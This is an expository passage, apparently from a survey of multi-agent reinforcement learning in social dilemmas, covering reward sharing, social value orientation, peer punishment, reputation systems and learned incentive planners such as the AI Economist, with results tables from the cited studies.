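With a target angle of 45°, this formula rewards equal shares, however small, rather than simply adding others' rewards. Universal free-riding is therefore still an equilibrium in the public goods game. If all five players keep their units, everyone gets 1 and the angle is 45°. If one player contributes alone, that player gets 0.6 while the others get 1.6, and the angle rises to about 69°. The contributor loses 0.4 and also incurs a penalty for missing the target.

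Contributing always moves an altruist's angle closer to its target of 90°. The change is smallest when the other four contribute, because the angle then moves only from 35° to 45°. If the formula uses radians, w has to exceed about 2.3 for this change to outweigh the loss of 0.4. Since the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, w would have to be ten times larger if every payoff were ten times larger.

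McKee and colleagues tested the method in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a variant of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches that stay bare once agents have stripped them. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target. In mixed populations, the targets varied around a mean with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The table gives average results at the end of training, and the collective return includes fines. An equality of 1 means all agents earned the same.

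| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: collective return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: collective return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

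Groups of equally altruistic agents earned a lot in total, but a few agents received most of it. An altruist comes closer to its target by earning less than the others, and not every agent can do that at once. Most agents ended up supporting the others, while a few collected the apples. McKee and colleagues regard this as a form of the lazy agent problem, since many agents had stopped learning to harvest.

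The median return, which is less sensitive to a few high earners, was higher in the mixed populations. In HarvestPatch it averaged 27.8, compared with 15.8 for uniform populations, and in Cleanup it averaged 14.4, compared with 4.2.

These results don't show clearly that diversity itself was responsible. McKee and colleagues trained uniform populations at 0°, 45° and 90°, and mixed ones with means from 15° to 75°, so the two groups share only the 45° mean. At 45°, mixing raised the collective return from 666 to 764 in HarvestPatch and from 1 to 6 in Cleanup, but these gains are small compared with the differences between means. A uniform population at 75° might have done as well as the mixed one. Among mixed populations with a high mean, those with a wider spread of targets had a higher median return in HarvestPatch, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant.

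In one successful mixed population for each game, the targets affected behaviour as expected. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and tended to go there while there were still apples to pick. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from others, which spread the harvest over more patches.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the angle in a simpler way:

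r̃ᵢ = rᵢ cos θ* + r̄ sin θ*

where r̄ is the average reward of the others. This is a weighted sum like the one at the start of this section. In the public goods game, contributing pays for any target between about 34° and 90°, including the 45° at which the earlier formula leaves free-riding stable. Two agents with the same social value orientation can therefore have different incentives.

Madhushani and colleagues trained groups of four agents with targets of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on two-player versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each encounter, agents collected tokens that represented cooperating or defecting, and the mix they held determined the payoffs. The four agents with different targets ranged from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating, while four agents without social rewards behaved much alike in each game.

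### How much sharing a dilemma needs

The threshold of 1/6 comes from a payoff table, which doesn't exist for a game such as Cleanup. Willis and colleagues estimate the corresponding threshold by training. In their scheme, called reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

r̃ᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ rⱼ

The self-interest level of a game is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. In the five-player public goods game, it is 0.6. A level close to 1 means a little sharing removes the dilemma. With n agents, the lowest possible level is 1/n, where every agent learns from the team's average reward.

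To estimate the level, Willis and colleagues first train agents without any exchange, adding players one at a time. They then lower s in steps and continue training the same agents after each step. This is a demanding test because the agents have to unlearn selfish habits. The estimate is the largest s at which the collective return is not statistically worse than the best measured. They run each experiment five times, with 9,000 episodes at every step.

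They applied the method to three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games and tests. Commons Harvest and Clean Up are seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup. The table shows the average collective return for the shares around the threshold.

| Share of own reward kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
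| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At the lower ends of these ranges, every other agent's reward counts 0.4 times as much as an agent's own in Commons Harvest, and half as much in Clean Up. Both weights are well above the 1/6 needed in the public goods game.

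The difference between the two games is less certain than their separate ranges suggest. Willis and colleagues treated a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1. In Clean Up, the p-value at a share of 0.29 was 0.06, so the more common threshold of 0.05 would have put both games in the same range.

In further runs, agents started from policies trained alone, which had no selfish habits towards others. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated level, although more slowly. Sharing at the estimated level also gave better results than a full team reward in both games. Willis and colleagues suggest that a larger stake in its own reward helps an agent learn what its actions achieve.

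Before the exchange, three agents in a recorded Clean Up run cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared and returned to it only after the apples had run out. After training with exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Its only reward was its share of the others' harvest.

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma by the paper's definition. Five players choose among red mushrooms, which give the eater 1 point; green ones, which give 2 points split among everyone; and blue ones, which give 3 points split among the others. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the collective return, and the group did best when one player defected.

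Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red ones, because the benefit of eating green ones comes much later, when other players eat the new growth. Agents whose group grew gradually during training did learn to eat green ones, so the others stuck to red ones because they failed to learn the better choice, not because selfishness paid off.

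### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Agents that always train together can come to depend on one another's habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The cars have to drive safely in both cases.

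Melting Pot separates the physical game from the agents in it. Researchers can train their agents in the game for as long as they like. The agents stop learning before the test, in which some of them play alongside a background population they have never met, trained in advance by Leibo and colleagues. Each combination of a game and a background population is called a scenario, and the first version of Melting Pot had more than 80.

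In resident scenarios, the tested agents outnumber the strangers, so these scenarios usually test whether the group keeps cooperating when a few outsiders are present. In visitor scenarios, the strangers outnumber the tested agents, and a tested agent may have to recognise and follow their conventions. Another kind of scenario uses only copies of a single tested agent, to show what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

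The tests penalise a fixed division of labour because the program draws each tested agent independently. Suppose one of seven agents trained for Clean Up is a full-time cleaner. If the program draws seven players from this population at random, with repeats allowed, it will omit the cleaner about a third of the time. Seven copies of the cleaner would keep the river clean but pick no apples.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the collective reward were often less robust in unfamiliar social situations than agents trained on their own rewards. This may be partly because the score is the average return of the tested agents and excludes the returns of the unfamiliar agents they interact with.

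In the public goods game, a tested agent that contributes gets 0.6 when placed with four free-riders, while a selfish one gets 1. The contributor also gives the free-riders 2.4 in total, which doesn't count towards its score. But when four tested agents are placed with one free-rider, contributors average 2.4 and selfish agents 1. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring what happens to the background population, since that may indicate how the agents would affect people.

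Willis and colleagues trained some agents with reward exchange and others without it, in separate runs, then put both kinds into the same games. In Commons Harvest, the group's total reward rose each time a cooperative agent replaced a selfish one. But an agent always earned more by being selfish, whatever the rest of the group did. The cooperative agents tended to leave the last apples in a patch, and the selfish ones typically ate them. Reward exchange had made this restraint worthwhile during training, but under the environment's own rewards it mainly benefited others.

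Madhushani and colleagues instead used the prosocial agents as training partners. They trained selfish agents against the group with different social value orientations, then tested the selfish agents in Melting Pot scenarios with unfamiliar partners. Some of these partners always cooperated, some always defected, and others cooperated only while the tested agent did. A method would score 1 if it had the best result in every scenario and 0 if it had the worst in every scenario.

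| Game | Trained against varied social value orientations | Trained against selfish agents | Ordinary selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Varied partners helped in the Stag Hunt, but the advantage was small and based on three training runs. The agents learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, because those are the best replies in that game. In Externality Mushrooms, including earlier, less skilled versions of the partners raised the score to 0.764 with the varied group and to 0.846 with the selfish group. Varying the partners' skill was more useful there than varying their social rewards.

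In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agents learned to exploit their prosocial training partners. They nearly always defected against unconditional cooperators in Chicken, and they defected against everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Because their training partners had cooperated no matter what the other player did, the selfish agents never learned that defecting could make a partner stop cooperating. They later defected against partners that would have rewarded cooperation, and scored below the ordinary selfish agent.

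Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a prosocial agent might be exploited in a social dilemma. For such games, they recommended considering agents whose cooperation depends on what their partners do.

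## Agents that fine one another

In peer punishment, the agents themselves decide whom to penalize. The designer only gives them a way to fine one another, such as the beam in Harvest that subtracts 50 from its target's reward. This suits systems that no single party controls, such as self-driving cars from competing companies on the same road.

In the five-player public goods game, a player gains 0.4 by keeping its unit. If the other four all contribute and each fines a free-rider δ, the free-rider loses 4δ, so the fines deter it when δ exceeds 0.1. This threshold rises to 0.2 if only two of them impose fines and to 0.4 if only one does, so small fines are enough only if everyone takes part.

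### Why each agent leaves the fining to others

Imposing a fine usually reduces the punisher's reward too. Suppose each fine takes 0.15 from the free-rider and 0.05 from the punisher. Four fines total 0.6 and three total 0.45, both more than the 0.4 gained by free-riding. Each contributor can therefore save 0.05 by not fining, as long as the other three still do. If two contributors stop fining, the remaining fines total only 0.3, so free-riding becomes worthwhile again and each of the other players loses 0.6. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which players benefit from deterrence even if they don't help impose the fines.

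*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) reviews several proposed solutions. One is a metanorm, a rule that agents also punish those who fail to punish. But then someone has to punish those who ignore the metanorm, and so on without end. A fund that everyone pays into before the game stops this regress, because it shows who hasn't paid even if nobody has defected yet, but it is also a first step back towards a central authority.

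Fines can also make it harder for cooperation to start. If contributors fine every free-rider, the first player to contribute in a group of free-riders loses 0.4 on its contribution and another 0.2 by imposing four fines. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) saw the effect of such losses when they simulated 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid. Each agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and gained 0.1 per neighbour by defecting. In each round, a cooperator had a 20 percent chance of fining all its defecting neighbours.

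Without fines, about 47 percent of the agents cooperated. Cooperation rose steadily with the size of the fine when imposing it only slightly reduced the punishing agent's own payoff, but when the reduction was large, small fines brought cooperation almost to zero. With a reduction of 0.4 per fine, for example, raising the fine from 0.62 to 0.63 changed the outcome from near-universal defection to a high level of cooperation. Near such thresholds, two runs with identical settings could end in opposite outcomes, depending on whether small clusters of cooperators survived the early decline.

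These agents could not cooperate without also fining, so they could avoid the cost of fining only by defecting. When that cost was 0.4, a cooperator lost an average of 0.08 per defecting neighbour, plus the 0.1 it lost by cooperating. Fines that are expensive to impose and too small to deter defection can therefore reduce cooperation.

### Paying agents to punish

The most direct remedy is to make punishing benefit the punisher. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested this with groups of five deep Q-learning agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In direct punishment, agents could punish their partner after each round. In third-party punishment, an agent that had not taken part in the game decided whether to punish. Each agent also had a public reputation. It rose by 1 when the agent cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector, and fell by 1 when it defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator.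 In some versions, the agents used these reputations to choose partners, so a good reputation could lead to more games.

An agent that punished another lost 10 points of reward, and its target lost 3, but the punisher got some reward back if the target had defected. When it got back 7, for a net loss of 3, the agents did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed in every version. Choosing partners by reputation did not solve the problem. When the punisher got back 12, for a net gain of 2, cooperation emerged in every version. The environment provided this reward and determined who counted as a defector, so the agents still depended on the designer for the two hardest parts of enforcing cooperation.

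Third-party punishment produced slightly more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most. But the total reward was highest with direct punishment and lowest with both. Punishing a defector lowers the group's total by 1, since the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3, whereas punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. Agents with direct punishment often punished cooperators at first, but learned to stop and punished only defectors. With third-party punishment, some agents were still punishing cooperators at the end. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation had spread so quickly that these agents met too few defectors to learn to punish only defectors.

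*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) proposed giving the fine to the agent that imposes it. In each round, an agent chooses its own action and can also name an action to penalise. If its partner has just taken that action, the fine moves from the partner to the agent. These transfers leave the group's total reward unchanged. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 1, Q-learning agents reached full cooperation after about 500 rounds with a fine of 2. In public goods games with 32, 64 and 128 agents, more than 90 percent cooperated.

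This design has a weakness, because it rewards any correct guess, whether or not the action deserved a fine. Once most agents cooperate, naming cooperation earns the most. In the game with 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents cooperated and named defection. About ten other cooperators and about four defectors named cooperation, and they kept collecting fines from cooperators until the end of training.

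Universal cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 2, if a player cooperates more than half the time, its partner does best to name cooperation, so the player does better to defect. If it cooperates less than half the time, its partner does best to name defection, so the player does better to cooperate. In equilibrium, each player cooperates half the time. Schmid and colleagues also noted the lack of a stable equilibrium in their analysis, and suggested that learning may have settled on cooperation because the agents explored less as training went on.

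### Boycotting agents that break a rule

Agents can also punish without a fine, by taking resources that a rule-breaker wants. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents that follow a rule to boycott those that break it. A detector identifies the rule-breakers from their past actions or rewards, and each compliant agent learns from

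r̃ᵢ = rᵢ − B · (average reward of the detected rule-breakers)

This resembles the sharing of rewards in the previous section, but with a negative weight, −B, on the rule-breakers.

In the first experiment, five agents collected apples under a rule against taking more than three at a time. Four agents complied and one took up to five apples at a time. When all five agents complied, each collected an average of 984.7 apples per episode.

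| Boycott weight B | Apples for the rule-breaker | Apples for each compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,063.3 | 976.0 |
| 0.5 | 1,013.9 | 963.8 |
| 1.0 | 891.7 | 949.5 |
| 1.5 | 871.7 | 948.6 |
| 2.0 | 818.0 | 909.9 |

When B was 1.0 or more, the rule-breaker collected fewer apples than it would have by complying. In a second experiment, the rule-breaker was also the strongest agent, and B had to reach 1.5 before it did better by complying.

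The boycott reduced everyone's harvest. At a B of 1.0, each compliant agent collected about 27 fewer apples than it did without a boycott. A compliant agent would therefore have a reason to leave the boycott to others, but Sun and colleagues ruled this out by building the term into every compliant agent. They also assumed that 80 percent of the agents comply from the start.

The rule in the first experiment did not protect the group's total. Without a boycott, four compliant agents and a rule-breaker collected about 4,967 apples, slightly more than the roughly 4,924 collected by five compliant agents. With a B of 1.0, the total fell to about 4,690. Although the experiment shows that a boycott can enforce a rule, it does not show that this rule was worth enforcing.

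A third experiment made eight of ten agents always comply with the rule and let the other two either comply or break it. Without a boycott, both did better by breaking it. With a B of 2, an agent whose counterpart complied got 728.1 by complying and 481.0 by breaking the rule. If its counterpart broke the rule, it got 683.1 by complying and 677.8 by breaking it too, a difference of less than 1 percent. Compliance by both therefore became the only equilibrium.

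### Rewarding agreement with the group

The boycott needs a detector that already knows the rule. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents learn from one another what deserves a penalty. In their classifier norm model, all agents can see every penalty and the situation that led to it. Each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that looks at the scene just before a possible penalty and estimates the probability that a penalty follows. The agent then receives a pseudo-reward, which is a shaping term paid only for punishing:

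- +α if it punishes and the classifier puts the probability at 0.5 or more;
- −β if it punishes and the classifier puts the probability below 0.5;
- 0 if it does not punish.

An agent therefore gains by punishing what the group usually punishes. In the main experiments, β was twice as large as α.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games in which the agents must agree on what work to do and share it. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, but all gain if they agree on one colour. In a version of Clean Up, the river contains two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the agents remove more of one kind than of the other. An agent's colour shows what work it did last and turns grey after it eats, so free-riders are easy to recognise.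 Agents punish with a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps. A second hit soon after removes the target for another 25 steps and subtracts 10 from its reward.

In both games, agents with the pseudo-reward agreed more often on one kind of work and earned a higher collective return than agents without it. The return included the losses from being punished but not the pseudo-reward. The number of hits stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Clean Up, so the improvement came from a change in which agents were hit. These results come from 20 training runs in the first game and 10 in the second.

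The pseudo-reward reinforces whatever pattern of punishment appears early in training, good or bad. In some runs of Allelopathic Harvest, the group settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it continue in Clean Up, the collective return rose quickly and then declined. They could not establish why, but suggest that random exploration may have led agents to punish cooperators, and that the classifier then learned to recommend this punishment. Alternatively, they suggest, the classifier may have forgotten how to recognise free-riding once it had become rare.

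Agents that learned only from penalties they witnessed did better than agents without the pseudo-reward, but worse than agents with public information.

### Fines that stop when they fail

APC, the method in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), imposes fines automatically according to a rule instead of rewarding agents for punishing. An agent therefore cannot learn to leave the fining to others.

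Before the agents learn their policies, each one trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would lower its own reward the most. The network assigns higher probabilities to more harmful actions. An action counts as defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely, which is 0.2 with five actions. The most harmful action brings the full fine of δ, and less harmful ones bring proportionally smaller fines. In a public goods game with partial contributions, a player who contributed 0.1 of a unit got 79 percent of the full fine, and one who contributed 0.2 got 70 percent. The punisher loses c from its own reward, scaled in the same way.

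APC also adjusts how likely an agent is to fine a particular partner. It divides training into periods of equal length and treats the fines in a period as a failure if the partner defected at least as often as in the previous period, or about as often as its long-run average. Periods with almost no defection never count as failures. The probability of a fine is then

p = 1 − (number of failed periods) / (number of past periods)

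If fines failed in two of five past periods, for example, the probability of a fine is 0.6. The first periods count as successes by default, but against a partner that always defects, every later period is a failure, so the probability falls towards zero. This saves the punisher money, but an agent that keeps defecting will eventually pay almost nothing.

For the five-player public goods game, Tang and colleagues derive the same threshold of 0.1 for δ, assuming that every player fines every free-rider. The cost of fining, c, does not affect the threshold because players pay it whether or not they contribute. Training required larger fines. A δ of 0.2 led to full cooperation only if c was at most 0.4, while a δ of 0.3 or more worked at every cost tested, up to 1.4.

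They then tested the method in four grid games, with five training runs each:

- In the Coin Game, two agents gain 1 for any coin, but taking a coin of the other's colour costs the other agent 2.
- In the Snowdrift Game, clearing a snow pile gives all four agents 6 and costs the one who clears it 4.
- In the Stag Hunt, a hare gives one of the four agents 1, while a stag gives a shared 10 but takes at least two hunters.
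- In Foraging, 12 agents collect berries worth 3. Some of them can also take forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently lowers the value of the common ones to 1.

The researchers set δ and c equal and chose their value for each game to offset the gain from defecting. In the Stag Hunt, for instance, three fines of 0.4 slightly exceed the value of a hare. The designer still sets the size of the fine, although the agents decide whom to fine.

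APC achieved the highest collective reward in the Stag Hunt and Foraging. It learned fastest in the other two games, where its closest competitor was D3C, a method in which agents learn to mix their rewards. The table compares the full APC with two reduced versions, one that replaces the trained predictor with a random network and one that fines every detected defection.

| Game | δ and c | Full method | Random predictor | No adaptive probability |
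|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 1.1 | 24.628 | 0.010 | 24.617 |
| Snowdrift Game | 2.1 | 119.618 | 31.804 | 119.458 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.4 | 18.960 | 0.014 | 18.959 |
| Foraging | 0.7 | 439.283 | 60.645 | 438.760 |

The scores depend heavily on fining the right actions, but removing the adaptive probability, which gives the method its name, lowers them by less than 0.2 percent. Tang and colleagues explain that when all agents use the method, they soon stop defecting, so the probability of a fine hardly matters. The adaptive probability made a visible difference against scripted partners that always defected, because agents without it kept fining those partners to no effect.

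The scores also count only the environment's rewards, not what agents lose when they fine or are fined. In the Coin Game, a full fine takes 1.1 from each of the two agents, which would lower their combined total by 2.2. The table therefore can't show whether APC is still ahead after these losses, or how much the adaptive rule reduces them.

Another limitation is that the predictor detects only harm to the fining agent's own reward at that step. An action can hurt one agent and still benefit the team, and in a game such as Harvest, the damage from stripping a patch of apples appears much later. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method only in fairly simple environments.

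### The classifier norm model in the Coin Game

Tang and colleagues also tested the methods that reward agents for punishing. In the Coin Game, both agents with the classifier norm model came to punish every action and never learned to collect coins. This can happen because, if the classifier expects a penalty in every situation, an agent can always earn the pseudo-reward α by punishing, without doing anything useful.

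Tang and colleagues ran this test while promoting a competing method, and their result contrasts with the higher returns that Vinitsky and colleagues measured in their own two games. Tang and colleagues attribute the model to a later paper by Yaman and colleagues (2022), and don't say whether they stopped training the classifier early, which Vinitsky and colleagues had found necessary. The Coin Game may also suit the model badly. With two agents, half of the behaviour that a classifier learns from can be the agent's own, so an agent that punishes often trains its own classifier to label punishment as approved. This is less of a problem with 16 agents, because each contributes a much smaller share of the behaviour.

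The method of Schmid and colleagues also did poorly in Tang and colleagues' tests on the Snowdrift Game, the Stag Hunt and Foraging. Its agents concentrated on the rewards for punishing and earned less from the environment than ordinary independent learners. Another baseline trained a separate network on the collective reward to decide whom to punish, but the network failed to find an effective strategy.

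### Reputations that scale an agent's reward

Agents can also influence one another through ratings, which cost the rater nothing. In Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent learns one policy for playing a social dilemma and another for rating its neighbours. An agent's reputation P is a running average of its neighbours' ratings, between 0 and 1, and it learns from

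r̃ᵢ = β rᵢ + (1 − β) P rᵢ

An agent's reward counts in full when its reputation is 1, but only a share β of it counts when its reputation is 0. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 1 and exploiting a cooperator gives 1.3. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, exploiting a cooperator is worth 1.3β, so cooperation gives the higher reward when β is below about 0.77. This threshold does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

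Multiplying reward by reputation has a side effect when rewards are negative. A cooperator surrounded by defectors makes a loss, which counts in full if its reputation is good but is reduced if its reputation is bad. The method also works only on agents whose designers have included reputation in the reward, whereas a fine takes reward from any agent it hits.

The rating policy learns to give ratings that improve the rater's own results, but it is penalised for disagreeing with others' ratings of the same agent. Ren and colleagues trained 400 agents on a grid, each playing with four neighbours. The table shows the share of agents that cooperated after training, averaged over five runs. In each pair of payoffs, the first number is what a defector gets against a cooperator and the second is what the cooperator gets. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 1, and mutual defection gives each 0.

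| Game and payoffs | No reputation | Reputation visible only | Reputation scales reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (1.1, −0.1) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (1.3, −0.3) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Chicken (1.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chicken (1.3, 0.3) | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag Hunt (0.9, −0.1) | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag Hunt (0.7, −0.3) | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

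In five of the six games, seeing one another's reputations was almost enough to get agents to cooperate. Scaling the reward was essential only in the harsher Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation there fell at first because the agents had not yet learned to give defectors bad ratings. Once they had, small clusters of cooperators grew and spread across the grid.

A small penalty for disagreeing on ratings increased cooperation, but too large a penalty reduced it. Cooperation was highest when the penalty had a weight of 0.2. When the reward for exploiting a cooperator was 1.37, a weight of 1, which made agreement as important as the rater's own results, led to the least cooperation of all the settings tested.

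## Incentives and taxes set by a learner

In the five-player public goods game, a designer can work out from the payoffs that a fine has to exceed 0.4. In most games, the designer can't calculate the right amount this way, and it may change as the agents learn. A program can instead learn how much to pay or fine the agents. This is harder than learning to play the game, because a payment or fine affects an agent's behaviour only by changing what the agent learns, so the effect appears only in later episodes.

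### A planner that looks one learning step ahead

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* describes a planner that observes the players' actions and then adds to or subtracts from each player's reward. Its objective is V, the sum of the players' expected rewards from the environment, which leaves out the planner's own payments. The planner first predicts how each player will update its policy:

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

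Here θᵢ stands for the parameters of player i's policy and ηᵢ for the size of its learning steps. Vᵢ is the player's expected reward from the environment, Vᵢᵖ is what it expects from the planner, and ∇ᵢ gives the direction in θᵢ that raises their sum fastest. If the updates are small, the total after the next step is approximately

V(θ + Δθ) ≈ V(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV(θ)

The payments affect only the second term, through Δθᵢ. The planner adjusts the payments in the direction that increases this term, the players make their updates, and the process repeats.

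In the public goods game, suppose that each player's only parameter is its probability of contributing, and that the planner pays b for each contribution. Raising the probability changes the player's own reward at a rate of b − 0.4 and the group total at a rate of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the player's next update changes its probability by 0.1(b − 0.4), which changes the total by 0.2(b − 0.4). If b is 0, the next update would lower the total by 0.08 per player. A higher b would improve this figure, so the planner raises b, and once b passes 0.4 the players start to contribute more often.

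The planner could also pay each player the sum of the other players' rewards, which would make any game fully cooperative. Because rewards and punishments may be costly in practice, the planner's objective subtracts a cost that grows with the expected payments.

This cost led the planner to change its method during training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it first rewarded cooperation. Once the players usually cooperated, rewarding them every time added a large cost, so the planner switched to punishing defection. It then intervened less and less because defection became rare.

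### What remained after the planner was switched off

The researchers trained pairs of players, each with a single parameter and a 25 percent chance of cooperating at the start. The players trained for 4,000 episodes with the planner, then another 4,000 without it. Mutual cooperation gave each player 3, and mutual defection gave each 1. In the table, the two numbers after each game are the payoffs to a defector and a cooperator, in that order, when they play each other. The percentages are the probability that both players cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

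| Game | Never a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (4, 0) | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken (3.5, 2) | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt (2, 0) | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in the Stag Hunt, where it is an equilibrium without any payments. The planner had to get the players to cooperate, but once they did, neither had a reason to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner had almost stopped paying by the end, but the players cooperated only because defection would still have been punished. When that threat disappeared, they learned to defect again.

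The result in Chicken varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The loss for the group was small because a defector and a cooperator together earn 5.5, compared with 6 for two cooperators. The average total after the switch-off was 5.73.

In another experiment, the planner could only move reward from one player to the other. Mutual cooperation remained at 98.9 percent in Chicken but fell to 91.4 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 69.2 percent in the Stag Hunt. Redistribution cannot make mutual defection worse for both players at once, which would be the most direct way to end it in the Stag Hunt.

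These results depend on the planner calculating the expected rewards exactly. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation reached only 61.3 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52.2 percent in Chicken, although the average payments were several times larger. In the Stag Hunt it still reached 96.0 percent. The planner also used the players' internal parameters. The researchers describe how it could infer these from the players' actions, but leave testing this to later work.

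### Workers who timed their income

In 2020, Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues introduced the AI Economist, in which a learned planner sets taxes in a simulated economy. Workers with different skills collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. At the start of each tax year, the planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. Both the workers and the planner learn by reinforcement. The planner's reward is the economy's productivity multiplied by a measure of equality. This product was 16 percent higher under the planner's taxes than under a tax formula from economic theory.

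Some workers learned to lower their tax by alternating between years of high and low income. This works when the rate falls as income rises, as it did over parts of the learned schedule. Suppose a worker pays 40 percent on the first 10 coins it earns each year and 10 percent on anything above that. It would pay 8 coins in tax if it earned 10 coins in each of two years, but only 5 if it earned nothing in the first year and 20 in the second. In the second case it produces just as much, but less of its income goes to the others.

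The planner can respond to tax avoidance because it learns from workers who are already avoiding tax, so the 16 percent gain includes the effects of avoidance. A designer who calculated the best rates for workers with steady incomes would have overestimated the revenue.

### Agents that learn what to pay one another

A planner needs the authority to change everyone's reward. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead lets each agent learn what rewards to give the others. Its method, LIO, gives every agent two networks. One is the agent's policy, which learns from the environment's rewards plus any rewards from other agents. The second sets the reward given to each of the other agents, based on what the giving agent observes and what the others have just done.

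Each round of training has four steps:

- The agents play an episode and pay one another.
- Each agent updates its policy, using the payments it received.
- The agents play another episode with their new policies.
- Each agent adjusts its payment network according to what it earned from the environment in this second episode.

For the last step, the agent has to know how its payments influenced the second episode. It first calculates how a small change in a payment would have changed the recipient's update, then how that change in the recipient's policy would have changed its own return. Multiplying these effects and adding them up over all recipients gives the direction in which to adjust the payments. The payment network maximises

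Jᵢ = E[Σ γᵗ rᵢ] − α Σ γᵗ |payments by agent i|

where rᵢ is the payer's environment reward in the second episode, and the payments are those from the first. The weight α sets how much the payer minds paying. The payments are not transfers, because the cost appears only in this objective and never reduces the reward from which the payer's policy learns.

If α is 1, a player in the five-player public goods game could gain by paying another to contribute. The contribution is worth 0.6 to the payer, and any payment above 0.4 makes contributing worthwhile for the recipient. In a group of ten, a contribution is worth only 0.3 to each player but costs the contributor 0.7, so no one would gain by paying for it alone. The other nine players could split the payment at about 0.08 each, but each would do better if the others paid, as with peer fines.

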